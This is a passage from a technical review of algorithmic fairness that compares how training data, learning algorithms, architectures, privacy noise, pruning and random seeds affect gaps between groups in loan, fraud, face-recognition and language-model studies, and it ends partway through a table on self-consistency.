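The share of an increase in the gap attributed to the data can depend on whether the developer changes the data or the learner first. Going from learner 1 on balanced data to learner 2 on skewed data raises the gap from 2 points to 12. If the developer changes the data first, the gap rises to 4 and then, with the new learner, to 12, so the data seem to account for 2 of the 10 added points, or 20%. If the developer changes the learner first, the gap stays at 2 and then rises to 12 when the data change, so the data seem to account for 100% of the increase.

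Averaging the two orders gives 60%, but that number is a convention. It would change if the developer compared learner 2 with some other learner, and it doesn't account for the 2 points that appear in every cell. The increase would split the same way in either order only if the effects added up. For example, if learner 2 had gaps of 5 and 7, the skew would add 2 points and learner 2 would add 3, whichever came first.

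The developer can still work out how much each change would help on its own. Switching to learner 1 would cut the gap by 8 points if the skewed data had to stay, and balancing the data would cut it by 10 if learner 2 had to stay. These reductions add up to 18 points, more than the whole gap, because both changes remove much of the same problem.

Ceccon and colleagues found a similar pattern for sex in the Adult data. Removing women from the training data widened the difference between logistic regression and random forests from 2 points to 9.

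### Models with and without errors

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*, formalize the idea that models inherit discrimination from data. They measure discrimination as the demographic parity difference, in both the recorded labels and the model's predictions. They state that a model without errors has exactly the same discrimination as its data, but that the two quantities are independent if the model makes errors.

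If a model is error-free, every prediction equals the recorded label, so the two scores match by definition. This result covers only the records on which the model is error-free, so it doesn't guarantee anything about new applicants. It also depends on the measure, because an error-free model always has an equal opportunity difference of zero, even when the labels are wrong.

"Independent" is too strong a word for the other result. Write *fp* for the share of a group that the model wrongly approves and *fn* for the share it wrongly refuses. Then

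gap in approvals = gap in base rates + (*fp* − *fn* in group A) − (*fp* − *fn* in group B).

For the scorecard in the loan example, the gap in approvals is 15 + (5 − 7.5) − (8 − 6) = 10.5 points. A group's *fp* − *fn* can't be larger in absolute value than its error rate, so the gap in approvals can differ from the gap in base rates by at most the sum of the two error rates. For the scorecard, that limit is 12.5 + 14 = 26.5 points. If the model were wrong about 1% of each group, the limit would be 2 points.

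The published proof also contains a slip. It describes a pattern of errors that supposedly gives a score of 1 whatever the data, but under the study's own formula, that score still depends on the data. A model that approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other would score 1 whatever the data. This example shows that an imperfect model can depart from its data, but not that the two are unrelated.

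Liu and colleagues add that a small error rate can lead to large discrimination. This holds for the overall error rate when the errors fall on a small group. If only 20 of the lender's 1,000 applicants came from group B and 12 of them repaid, a model could refuse all 12, which would add just 1.2 percentage points to its overall error rate but change the approval gap by 60 points.

Their other example comes closer to the stronger claim. Two women and two men apply, and one woman and one man succeed. The only usable feature is a performance rating, which is high for the successful woman and low for the other three. The most accurate rule selects anyone with a high rating, so it selects one of the two women and neither man. The groups are equal in size and have equal base rates, yet their selection rates differ by 50 percentage points.

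Liu and colleagues' example shows that balance and equal base rates aren't enough to prevent a discriminatory model. They conclude that fair data can produce one, but the data contain a relevant difference, since the rating identifies the successful woman and misses the successful man. Selecting all four people would remove the gap but would be right about two of them instead of three.

### A regression that underrates women

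Predicting a number instead of a yes-or-no outcome can produce a gap in another way. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, predicted the university grades of 43,303 students from their scores on nine entrance exams. They used three standard methods: least-squares regression (which fits a line by minimising squared error), a neural network and a random forest. All three predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women.

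The researchers then built learners that let the user limit such behaviour. The user chooses a measure *g* that is above zero when a model behaves unacceptably, and a small probability *δ*. The learner must satisfy

Pr(*g*(model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

In this experiment, the average errors for men and women had to be within 0.05 grade points of each other with about 95% probability. Two versions of the new regression largely removed the bias.

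Because all five learners had the same student data, the result fits the definition of a learner's contribution, but it doesn't show why the standard learners underrated women. Limiting the gap between men and women still requires group labels, because a learner can't measure the gap without them. Unlike the data repairs that Hooker criticises, though, it doesn't require a list of every proxy.

A simple construction shows how a regression can make this kind of error without any imbalance in group size. Suppose half the students are women, with an average grade of 3.2, and half are men, with an average of 2.8. Each student's exam score equals the grade they will later earn plus random noise, and the noise accounts for half of all the variation in scores. Because the scores are noisy, least squares moves each prediction halfway towards the overall average:

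predicted grade = 3.0 + 0.5 × (score − 3.0).

The average prediction is 3.1 for women, which is 0.1 too low, and 2.9 for men, which is 0.1 too high. The groups are equal in size, the grades are correct and the exam is equally noisy for everyone, yet the average errors differ by 0.2 points. Adding more women to the data wouldn't remove this difference.

A different learner could remove the gap. If it used each exam score directly as its prediction, its average error would be zero for both sexes, but its average squared error would be twice that of the original regression. A learner that fitted a separate constant for each sex would also remove the gap and be slightly more accurate than the original regression, but it would use the protected attribute, which could count as disparate treatment.

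The construction proves that unequal group sizes aren't necessary for a biased regression. But it doesn't support the stronger claim, because women and men in it earn different average grades. The learner turns that real difference into an error against the group with the higher grades.

### What a language model learns about nurses

Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues more broadly that bias in language models follows from what they are built to do. The training objective rewards a model for assigning high probability to text that people have written. To do this well, he argues, a model has to capture much of what shaped that text, including people's stereotypes.

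Resnik illustrates the problem with three facts about nurses in America: they are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means, while the other two just happen to be true. Using the second is harmless, but it would be wrong to assume from the third that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. All three facts appear in text as patterns of words, and Resnik argues that a model trained only to predict words has no basis for telling them apart.

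Resnik doesn't expect training on human preferences to solve this. It replaces the biases of a huge number of writers with those of a much smaller group of raters, whose norms may soon be out of date. Developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its original state, because otherwise it can lose useful abilities. He cites work by Hofmann and colleagues on models that described African Americans positively when asked about them directly but still showed prejudice against their dialect.

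Critics have raised opposing objections to the argument, and Resnik answers several of them. Some critics find it obvious that any system has a point of view. Others ask for evidence of harm, and he concedes that he found few systematic studies of harm outside the laboratory. When critics point out that people are biased too, he replies that a model's design is easier to change than a society.

The most important objection is that models might learn to separate meaning from statistical pattern. Stephen Downes, commenting on his website, doubts Resnik's claim that they can't. Resnik acknowledges he has no proof. He also argues that a model's answers can't settle the question, because a bias can persist internally even when the answers look fine. That caution is reasonable, but it makes his claim hard to test by the usual methods.

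His formula for harmful bias doesn't help. It takes the inverse of the difference between a model's outputs and what they would be if the model had no access to information it shouldn't use. A model that ignored gender completely would show no difference, so its harmful bias would be infinite. The formula makes more sense without the inversion.

The OLMo results fit only part of the argument. Occupational stereotypes persisted through post-training in OLMo 3, but the older OLMo 7B had the opposite overall skew from its pretraining data.

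Resnik blames the design of language models, but the stereotypes in his account come from the text. Under the definition above, he compares today's learners with a hypothetical one that keeps the meaning of words separate from how people use them. He suggests working toward such a learner but doesn't propose a specific system, so nobody can yet measure the difference it would make. He also accepts that his conclusion might change if developers trained models on carefully selected text instead of a vast unsorted sample, which would change the data but not the learner.

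## Different algorithms trained on the same data

Resnik's alternative learner is hypothetical, but developers working with loan records, fraud checks or face photographs can choose among many existing learners. Several studies have trained different learners on the same data and compared the resulting gaps between groups. The learners usually differ in accuracy too, so a larger gap may only reflect a less accurate model.

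### Decision trees and random forests

A decision tree sorts people with a series of questions about their features, and a random forest combines many such trees. In *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems*, Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2019) trained both types of model on the Adult and German loans data, using 30 random seeds for each set-up. Random forests generally had larger gaps between groups in favourable predictions than single trees.

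The size of the difference depended on how the researchers prepared the data. When they removed low earners from the Adult dataset until both outcomes were equally common, single decision trees tended to show a smaller gap between men and women than the training labels did, while forests trained on the same records tended to show a larger gap than the labels.

Valentim and colleagues made another version of the Adult dataset with equal numbers of high-earning men, low-earning men, high-earning women and low-earning women. Men and women were then equally represented and equally likely to be high earners, but the gap in predictions between them was about as large as when everyone was kept in the data. Valentim and colleagues attribute this to other variables that act as proxies for sex.

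The forests were also better predictors than the trees, so this isn't a comparison at equal accuracy. Valentim and colleagues suspect that the random choice of features inside a forest widens the gap. Another possible explanation is that the single trees, which could ask up to 30 questions in a row, fitted chance patterns and made more haphazard mistakes. Haphazard mistakes shrink a gap. If a model reverses a share *r* of its decisions at random in both groups, then

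new gap = old gap × (1 − 2*r*).

Reversing 15% of decisions shrinks a 20-point gap to 14 points. The model then works worse for everyone but looks fairer by both approval rates and true positive rates.

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) compared more algorithms on five datasets, the smallest of which covers 118 firefighters seeking promotion. It tested four ordinary algorithms (logistic regression, decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes, which treats each feature as separate evidence) and several designed to be fair. No algorithm was both the fairest and the most accurate on every dataset.

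Friedler and colleagues randomly split each dataset into training and test records ten times, and the results of a single algorithm varied widely between splits. A difference between two algorithms on one split is therefore weak evidence that the algorithms themselves differ. They also found that measures comparing groups' error rates tended to correlate with overall accuracy, so the objection that disparity merely follows from accuracy is stronger for those measures than for demographic parity.

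### Newer models for tables

Two kinds of algorithm now dominate prediction from tables. Boosted-tree algorithms, such as XGBoost, build decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that developers train once on a huge number of tables, mostly synthetic. A bank can then give such a model its labelled records as examples and get predictions for new applicants without further training.

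*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds with older methods on 120 tasks from American census surveys. The tasks cover every combination of five outcomes, such as income and employment, three protected attributes and eight states. The table gives averages over all the tasks, with gaps in percentage points.

| Learner | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
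|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 77.1% | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| TabPFNv2.5 (foundation model) | 77.0% | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| Random forest | 74.5% | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 11.6 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.6% | 10.6 | 9.3 |

Accuracy varies by 5.5 points across these learners, but their average gaps hardly differ. The most accurate learners have slightly larger demographic parity differences, though we would expect smaller ones if weak models caused the gaps. The older methods and XGBoost ran at their default settings, so tuning might have changed how they compare with the others.

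Learners with similar average gaps may still differ on individual tasks, since one may have the larger gap in one state and the smaller gap in another. The published spread around each average gap is about as large as the gap itself. The study attributes this spread to three random seeds, but such a wide spread in an average over 120 tasks more likely reflects differences between the tasks. If so, the gap depends much more on the task than on which of these six learners a developer picks.

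Tree-based methods may have an advantage for the groups on which a model performs worst. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, tested more than 340,000 combinations of learners and settings on eight datasets. Tree-based methods performed well even compared with methods designed to be fair or robust, and their results depended less on the settings. Some of the specially designed methods did well on one measure and badly on another.

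### Learners with equal accuracy

Two learners can have the same overall accuracy but very different gaps in accuracy between groups. In the loan example, where 80% of applicants belong to group A, a learner that is right about 86% of each group has an overall accuracy of 86%. So does one that is right about 88% of group A and 78% of group B. The largest possible gap shrinks as overall accuracy approaches 100%. If a model is right about 98% of all applicants, it can be wrong about at most 10% of group B.

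Gaps like these can come from the statistical bias and variance that Chen, Johansson and Sontag described. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that when a type of model can't represent an accurate solution for a group, no amount of data removes the disparity. It also proves that learning from a limited sample can produce a disparity even when a perfectly fair and accurate solution exists.

Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) provide some real comparisons at equal accuracy in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*. They trained five learners on 500 records from each of four datasets. Before drawing the records, they removed 70% of certain people, such as women with long working hours in the Adult data, to imitate people declining to take part. The table shows learners whose accuracy was the same to the nearest percentage point. The equalised odds difference is the larger of the gaps between groups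 in true positive rates and in false positive rates. Both measures are in percentage points and averaged over two protected attributes.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Learner | Demographic parity difference | Equalised odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 81% | Random forest | 16 | 33 |
| Adult | 81% | Logistic regression | 21 | 37 |
| Adult | 81% | TabPFN | 23 | 34 |
| Law students | 88% | Random forest | 12 | 23 |
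| Law students | 88% | Small neural network | 16 | 35 |
| Bank customers | 97% | Random forest | 8 | 39 |
| Bank customers | 97% | Small neural network | 11 | 58 |

Accuracy can't explain these differences. Random forests were also less biased than the neural network for law students in samples drawn without removing anyone, with an equalised odds difference of 33 points compared with 46 for the network. They had no such advantage in the fourth dataset, on heart disease, where the two algorithms had nearly the same demographic parity difference.

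The figures are less precise than they look, because they average only five runs and the largest gaps are based on few people. For example, a model that is right about 97% of bank customers can have a 58-point gap only if the people it fails on make up at most about 6% of the test records.

Random forests do best in this table, though they did worse than single trees in the earlier study. Liu, Khalil and Goel's forests had 50 trees with at most five questions in a row, while Valentim and colleagues' forests had 10 trees with up to 30. A developer therefore can't infer much about a model's fairness from the name of its algorithm.

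Training algorithms can also be designed to reduce gaps between groups. Kenfack and colleagues trained a foundation model called FairTFM on 300,000 synthetic tables, treating one randomly chosen feature in each table as the protected attribute. One part of the network learns to predict that attribute, and training penalises the rest of the network when the attribute is easy to predict. With a mild penalty, FairTFM was 72.9% accurate on the 120 census tasks, almost the same as logistic regression. Its demographic parity difference was 7.7 points, compared with 10.7 for logistic regression, and its equal opportunity difference was 6.5 points, compared with 9.4.

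FairTFM needs group labels for the people in the example records, though not for the people it makes predictions about. Ordinary learners don't use group information in this way, so a closer comparison is with a network that had the same design, source of synthetic tables and training budget but no fairness components. On ten of the tasks, the two reached similar accuracy, and FairTFM had smaller gaps throughout training.

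When two algorithms are about equally accurate, which one is fairer can depend on the measure of fairness. FairTFM with a strong penalty was 68.8% accurate, and FairPFN, a foundation model designed for a different definition of fairness, was 69.0% accurate. FairPFN had a smaller demographic parity difference than FairTFM (4.3 points against 5.9) but a larger equal opportunity difference (6.9 points against 2.5).

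These results matter for lenders because a company may be able to reduce the gap at little cost by finding an equally accurate model. Researchers call the set of roughly equally accurate models for a task the Rashomon set, and *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) discusses whether the law should require companies to search it. The answer depends partly on how much smaller the gap is when a company searches than when it chooses a model arbitrarily.

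Searches for less discriminatory models often find them. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) describes a search that varied the type of model and the features, discarded models more than 10% less accurate than the best, and looked among the rest for models with smaller disparities. Models with similar accuracy were often meaningfully fairer. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), retraining on resampled data changed disparities much more than accuracy. The main exception was random forests trained on American mortgage records, where choosing the model with the smallest disparity could lower accuracy by about 5%. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) compares families of models on applicants' data and finds no single best algorithm for fairness.

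A better algorithm doesn't cancel the effect of the data, however. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021) trained two ordinary neural networks and seven variants designed to reduce bias to tell even digits from odd ones, treating each picture's background colour as its group. As they cut the share of blue backgrounds in the training data from 50% to 0.1%, all nine methods became less fair and less accurate on pictures with blue backgrounds, even though the test set stayed balanced.

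### Two fraud detectors that fail in opposite ways

Banks and police forces also use outlier detection, which flags unusual people without learning from recorded outcomes, so wrong labels can't bias it. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) found that it can still treat groups differently, depending on both the algorithm and the shape of the data.

They simulated two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each, with equal shares of true outliers. Of the 15 features, five revealed a person's group, five revealed whether the person was an outlier, and five revealed neither. They then altered group B's data in one way at a time and tuned each detector to the altered data, so that poor settings wouldn't distort the comparison.

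The table covers three detectors. Local outlier factor compares how isolated a person is with how isolated that person's neighbours are. Isolation forest cuts the data at random points and flags people who end up alone after only a few cuts. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, compresses and reconstructs each record and flags those it reconstructs badly.

| Change to group B | Local outlier factor | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
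|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people, spread more thinly | Flags too few in B and wrongly flags more in A | Flags too many in B | Flags too many in B, but less severely |
| Fewer true outliers | More of its flags in B are wrong | Same | Same |
| More varied features, with scattered outliers | Makes more mistakes about B | Same | Same |
| Several small clusters | Flags mostly B, and eventually nobody in A | Slightly unfair to B | Flags too many in B |

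The first row shows two algorithms harming opposite groups. Suppose a bank is looking for fraud, and honest customers are 1 unit apart in group A but 5 units apart in group B. Each group has one fraudster, who is 10 units from the nearest honest customers. Local outlier factor then works roughly as follows:

1. It measures how far each fraudster is from their neighbours, which is 10 units in both groups.
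2. It measures how far those neighbours are from their own neighbours, which is 1 unit in A and 5 in B.
3. It divides the first distance by the second. The fraudster in A scores 10 and the one in B scores 2, while honest customers in both groups score about 1.
4. If the bank investigates anyone who scores above 3, it catches the fraudster in A and misses the one in B.

Isolation forest has the opposite problem. If the customers span 100 units, a random cut has a 5% chance of landing between two neighbouring honest customers in B but only a 1% chance in A. The algorithm therefore needs fewer cuts to isolate honest customers in B, so the bank investigates more of them. Fraudsters are equally easy to isolate in both groups, because a cut is equally likely to land in either 10-unit gap.

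In the simulations, each detector flagged as many people as there were true outliers, so when local outlier factor missed outliers in B, it flagged honest people in A instead.

Isolation forest deteriorated more than local outlier factor as B became sparser, but that difference in overall performance can't explain why one algorithm burdens A and the other burdens B.

Ding and colleagues also proved that these failures can occur when the groups have equal sizes and equal base rates. The detectors would treat the groups differently even though a balance index would be 1 and the gap in base rates zero. They conclude that algorithmic bias can have sources other than biased data, because one group may naturally be more spread out than another even in properly collected data. But the spread is still a difference between the groups, so this doesn't show that a learner can create a disparity from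 groups that are alike.

A fourth detector, designed to flag both groups at similar rates, performed well when B was sparser but still made many more false accusations in B when B formed several clusters. The experiments used only simulated data, with simple shapes and one alteration at a time, so they show how these failures can happen but not how common they are in real fraud systems.

### Architectures for face recognition

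Gwilliam and colleagues found that the racial mix of the training data mattered more than the training method, but all their networks had the same architecture. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) varied the architecture and concluded that "biases are actually inherent to neural network architectures themselves".

Researchers trained 29 architectures in 355 runs, varying the training objective, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). The data were gender-balanced selections from two collections of celebrity photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2. Each network had to find another photograph of the same person in a gallery, and it made an error if the photograph it rated most similar showed somebody else.

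For each photograph, the study counted how many photographs of other people came closer to it than one of the right person. Its measure of disparity, called rank disparity, is the difference between the average counts for men and women. A few very bad cases can dominate it. In a test set with 1,000 photographs of women, a single photograph with a count of 2,000 raises the women's average by 2, about the size of the smaller disparities on CelebA.

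Accuracy predicted disparity poorly. Among networks with an error rate below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2, so error accounted for about 1% and 8% of the variation in disparity. The most accurate networks had low disparity on VGGFace2 but not on CelebA.

Dooley and colleagues then ran an automated search for networks that were accurate and fair. The search started from DPN, the design with the lowest error on both datasets, and could vary the training settings and the network's basic building block, which had 729 possible versions. The next table compares networks with similar error rates, including some that the researchers combined with existing methods for reducing bias.

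| Training data | Network | Error | Rank disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | DPN | 3.56% | 0.27 |
| VGGFace2 | Network found by the search | 3.66% | 0.23 |
| VGGFace2 | DPN, trained to hide gender | 4.76% | 0.34 |
| VGGFace2 | ReXNet, trained to hide gender | 4.75% | 0.25 |
| VGGFace2 | Swin | 5.47% | 0.38 |
| VGGFace2 | ReXNet, with margins that differ by group | 5.47% | 0.26 |
| CelebA | First network found by the search | 3.25% | 2.18 |
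| CelebA | Second network found by the search | 3.22% | 1.96 |

The clearest case is the two networks trained to hide gender. They used the same data and the same method for reducing bias and had almost the same error, but DPN's disparity was about a third larger than ReXNet's. The search helped less on VGGFace2, where it cut disparity by 15% compared with plain DPN and slightly raised the error. On CelebA, the improvement over the standard ArcFace network is hard to judge because the study gives two error rates for ArcFace, 4.35% in the text and 11.30% in a table.

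The study's most striking result is a disparity of 0.03 on CelebA, which the researchers got by taking a network found by the search and randomly changing some training labels for the gender it recognised better. Doing the same with two other networks from the search more than doubled their disparity, to 5.46 and 4.50, and raised their error to about 12%. Because the method reduced disparity in only one of three networks, that success looks more like luck than evidence of a dependable method. It also came from changing the data as well as the architecture.

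These results show that architecture affects disparity, but calling bias "inherent" to an architecture is too strong. If it were, the same designs should be fairest on every dataset. DPN and ReXNet achieved some of the best combinations of error and disparity on both datasets, but several other designs did so only on CelebA. The best training settings also differed between architectures. One did best with the ArcFace objective, and another did best with either of two alternatives.

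Dooley and colleagues cite work by Cherepanova and colleagues in which untrained networks with random weights showed the same biases as trained ones. Training data therefore can't be the only cause. The test photographs could be a cause, since even an untrained network will make more mistakes about women if hair and make-up vary more in their pictures than in men's.

The researchers also tested their networks on photographs labelled by race and age and found smaller disparities than in existing networks. They reused the trained networks instead of training each architecture again on new data, so the result shows that these particular models keep their advantage on new photographs, but it is weaker evidence about the architectures themselves. The last layer of the network that the search found on VGGFace2 also contained less information about gender. A classifier could correctly guess gender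 from it 70% of the time, compared with 86% to 91% for three versions of DPN.

### Privacy noise and pruned weights

Developers also make choices for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as protecting privacy or saving memory, and these choices can reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones.

Differential privacy adds random noise, and the same amount of noise distorts a small group's statistics more than a large group's. Suppose the lender publishes how many people in each group repaid and adds noise of typically 10 people to each count. Group A's repayment rate shifts by about 10/800, or 1.3 percentage points, and group B's by 10/200, or 5 points. If B had 2,000 records instead of 200, its rate would shift by only half a point, so the distortion depends more on the number of people in the group than on its share of the data.

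When developers train a neural network with differential privacy, they usually also limit how much any one record can change the model's weights. This can keep training from correcting large errors on a minority group. Suppose 80 records from group A would each raise a weight by 1, and 20 records from group B, the minority, would each lower it by 6. Without the limit, the total is 80 − 120 = −40, so the weight falls, which helps B. If no record may change the weight by more than 1, the total is 80 − 20 = 60, so the weight rises instead.

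Pruning makes a network smaller and faster by deleting weights, often those closest to zero. A weight can be close to zero because it is useless, or because it helps only a few people. Many learners penalise large weights to avoid fitting chance patterns. In a simple regression with separate yes-or-no features for two groups of people, a feature whose true effect is 1 gets the weight

*n* / (*n* + *λ*),

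where *n* is the number of records with the feature and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. With a penalty of 50, a feature that applies to 800 records gets a weight of 0.94, and one that applies to 20 records gets 0.29. Deleting every weight below 0.3 removes only the second. Even if the model then got all 20 of those records wrong, its overall accuracy on the 820 records would fall by at most 2.4 points.

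Pruning doesn't have to widen gaps between groups, because a developer can take the groups into account when choosing which weights to delete. Dooley and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues that used pruning to reduce bias in face recognition. That work covered only two architectures and one fixed combination of settings.

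## Differences between runs that change only the random seed

When researchers train each algorithm only once, a difference between two algorithms may be due to chance. Training one algorithm twice on the same records can produce two different models, because several parts of training are random:

- Starting weights: a neural network begins with random weights, which training then adjusts.
- The order of examples: the training program shuffles the records and adjusts the weights after each small batch. One pass through all the records is an epoch, and the program usually reshuffles before the next one.
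- Random subsampling: a random forest grows each tree from a random sample of the records. Many networks use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

The random seed sets all of these. It hardly matters for an ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution.

Two runs of one algorithm, like two different algorithms, can be equally accurate overall but treat a small group differently. If a second run of the lender's training program got 12 more decisions right than the scorecard for group A and 12 fewer for group B, the accuracy difference would grow from 1.5 to 9 percentage points. The two models would still score equally in training that aims only for overall accuracy.

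### Sixteen identical runs

In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) kept even the seed fixed. They trained image classifiers 16 times with each of 22 methods for reducing bias and five ordinary baselines, using the same data, starting weights and order of examples each time. The models still differed because computers do many of the calculations in parallel and may add numbers in a different order in each run, which changes how the results are rounded.

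For one method designed to reduce bias, the demographic parity difference ranged from 27.3% to 39.9% across the 16 runs, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. This range of 12.6 points was the largest among 189 combinations of method and measure. For an ordinary network trained on the COCO photographs, the demographic parity difference varied by less than 0.1 points.

Even so, relying on a single run can reverse a conclusion. One method for reducing bias had a bias amplification score of 6.1% in one run, while the baseline scored 7.8% in one run. Averaged over 16 runs, the method scored 8.7% and the baseline 7.4%, so the method made the bias worse. Qian and colleagues found that single runs could mislead in this way in 14 of 154 comparisons. Of the 32 papers on fairness in deep learning that they surveyed, only 11 reported repeated runs.

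### The last examples in training

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested which random element matters most by training small networks to predict incomes from American census records. They trained 50 networks with different starting weights but the same order of examples, and another 50 with the same starting weights but different orders. After each epoch, they averaged the gaps between men and women in true positive and false positive rates.

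Networks that saw the examples in the same order had gaps that rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. The average correlation was 0.04 for networks that shared only their starting weights. The results were similar for predicting employment and for recognising smiles in photographs.

The most recent training examples had the most effect on the gap. When Ganesh and colleagues continued training 1,000 networks with different histories on the same sequence of batches, the networks' gaps soon converged. They also rearranged the records so that the last batches held equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. One epoch in this order reduced the gap about as much as established methods for reducing bias, with little loss of overall performance. Ending with three low-earning women for every high-earning one widened the gap. A balance index would be the same for both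 orders because they contain the same records.

High-earning women were the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income. The share of them whose predictions changed between epochs was almost twice as high as in any other group.

The gaps across the late epochs of one run were distributed much like the final gaps of 200 separate runs. A developer could therefore estimate the spread by testing one network after each late epoch instead of training many networks. This may not work for other kinds of training, because developers often make smaller adjustments to the network towards the end, which would weaken the influence of the last examples, and because large language models may see most of their training text only once.

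### Repeated runs of speech and language models

Large models can also vary between seeds. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition model on 460 hours of recordings with six different seeds. The share of words the six models got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on new recordings of the same kind, but by 8.57 points on a separate collection with more varied speakers. An ordinary check after training, which uses recordings like the training data, would have missed this difference.

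Ginjala and colleagues also compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses audio. In an experiment that combined three seeds with three levels of compression, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups and compression for 8%. For gaps by gender and age, compression accounted for about 90%. When they used 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed produced more spread than compression in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23.

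There is less evidence about language models that produce text, partly because repeated training is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) studied copies of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, pretrained with different seeds. A score for gender bias in how the models interpreted pronouns had a standard deviation of 0.11 across seeds, compared with the 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference.

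In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and also found large variation in gender bias scores. They attribute it to unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between the models. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), a measure of bias in a Llama model's hidden states barely varied across three fine-tuning runs (standard deviation 0.003). Seed effects therefore depend heavily on the measure. The OLMo studies described earlier followed single released models, so they can't show how much of the shift towards women would recur in another run.

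### Sampling error in a small test group

Measured disparities vary partly because the models differ and partly because of sampling error, the effect of who happens to be in the test set. Retraining doesn't remove sampling error.

Suppose a test set includes 50 people from a group whose correct outcome is positive, and the model finds 40 of them. The true positive rate is 80%, and its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

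√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 91%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many people.

Suppose that the models' real true positive rates have a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. The table shows the approximate standard error of the average rate when every run uses the same test set.

| Positives in the test group | One run | Average of ten runs |
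|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.4 points | 5.7 points |
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 1.1 points |

Repeating the training hardly reduces the uncertainty when there are 50 positives. With 5,000, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from training, and averaging ten runs removes much of it.

A small test group can also make runs look more different than they are. If two models have the same true positive rate in the population but classify 9 of the 50 people differently, their measured rates will typically differ by about 6 percentage points, or 3 people.

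Ginjala and colleagues separated the two sources by enlarging their test set for accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. The confidence interval for one run shrank to a ninth of its width, but the spread between seeds hardly changed, so the models really did differ. Much of the difference was in overall accuracy, however. The disparity between accents correlated at 0.94 with the overall error rate, compared with 0.31 for their main measure of the gap between ethnic groups.

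### How many runs a comparison needs

If one algorithm's disparity has a standard deviation of *s* between runs, two single runs of it will differ by more than 2.77*s* about 5% of the time. If *s* is 3 points, an 8-point difference between two algorithms, or between a model trained on a balanced dataset and one trained on a skewed dataset, could therefore be chance.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *d*, a researcher needs roughly

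16 × *s*² / *d*²

runs of each algorithm. With *s* at 3 points, that means 4 runs to detect a difference of 6 points, 16 runs for 3 points and 64 runs for 1.5 points. Very small numbers of runs need a few extra, because the estimate of *s* is itself uncertain. Ten runs of each, the number Ceccon and colleagues used, would usually detect a difference of about 4 points.

Qian and colleagues recommend the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the runs by disparity and checks whether one algorithm's runs tend to rank higher. With three runs of each algorithm, its two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10, even if every run of one algorithm has a higher disparity than every run of the other. With four runs of each, it can fall to 0.03. Levene's test checks whether disparity varies more between runs of one algorithm than between runs of the other.

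These tests treat the data as fixed. To show that a difference would hold for other people, a researcher also needs a large test group and should repeat the comparison with new samples of training and test records.

### Decisions that flip between models

The gap between groups can stay small while decisions about individuals change. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, drew 101 random samples from the same training records, trained a model on each and compared the models' decisions about the same people in the test set. They repeated this for ten splits of the data. The models therefore differed in their training samples, not just their seeds.

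For each person, they calculated self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree. If *a* of the 101 models predict one outcome and *b* predict the other, it is

1 − 2*ab* / (101 × 100).

If 101 models split 90 to 11 on a prediction, two of them chosen at random agree with probability 0.80, compared with 0.495 if they split 51 to 50. For random forests trained on COMPAS, this probability was below 0.7 for about half of the defendants and about 0.5 for nearly a quarter, so the prediction for that quarter was close to random. Such disagreement was almost equally common among white and non-white defendants. In the Adult data, predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

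Cooper and colleagues then let the models vote, but made no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75. Reaching that threshold requires about 85% of the models to agree. Someone else would have to decide the cases without a prediction. Cooper and colleagues report that most of the benchmarks were close to fair once they accounted for arbitrariness in this way. The table gives three of their results, as gaps in percentage points.

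| Dataset, groups and type of error | Average of single models | Voting with abstention |
|---|---|---|
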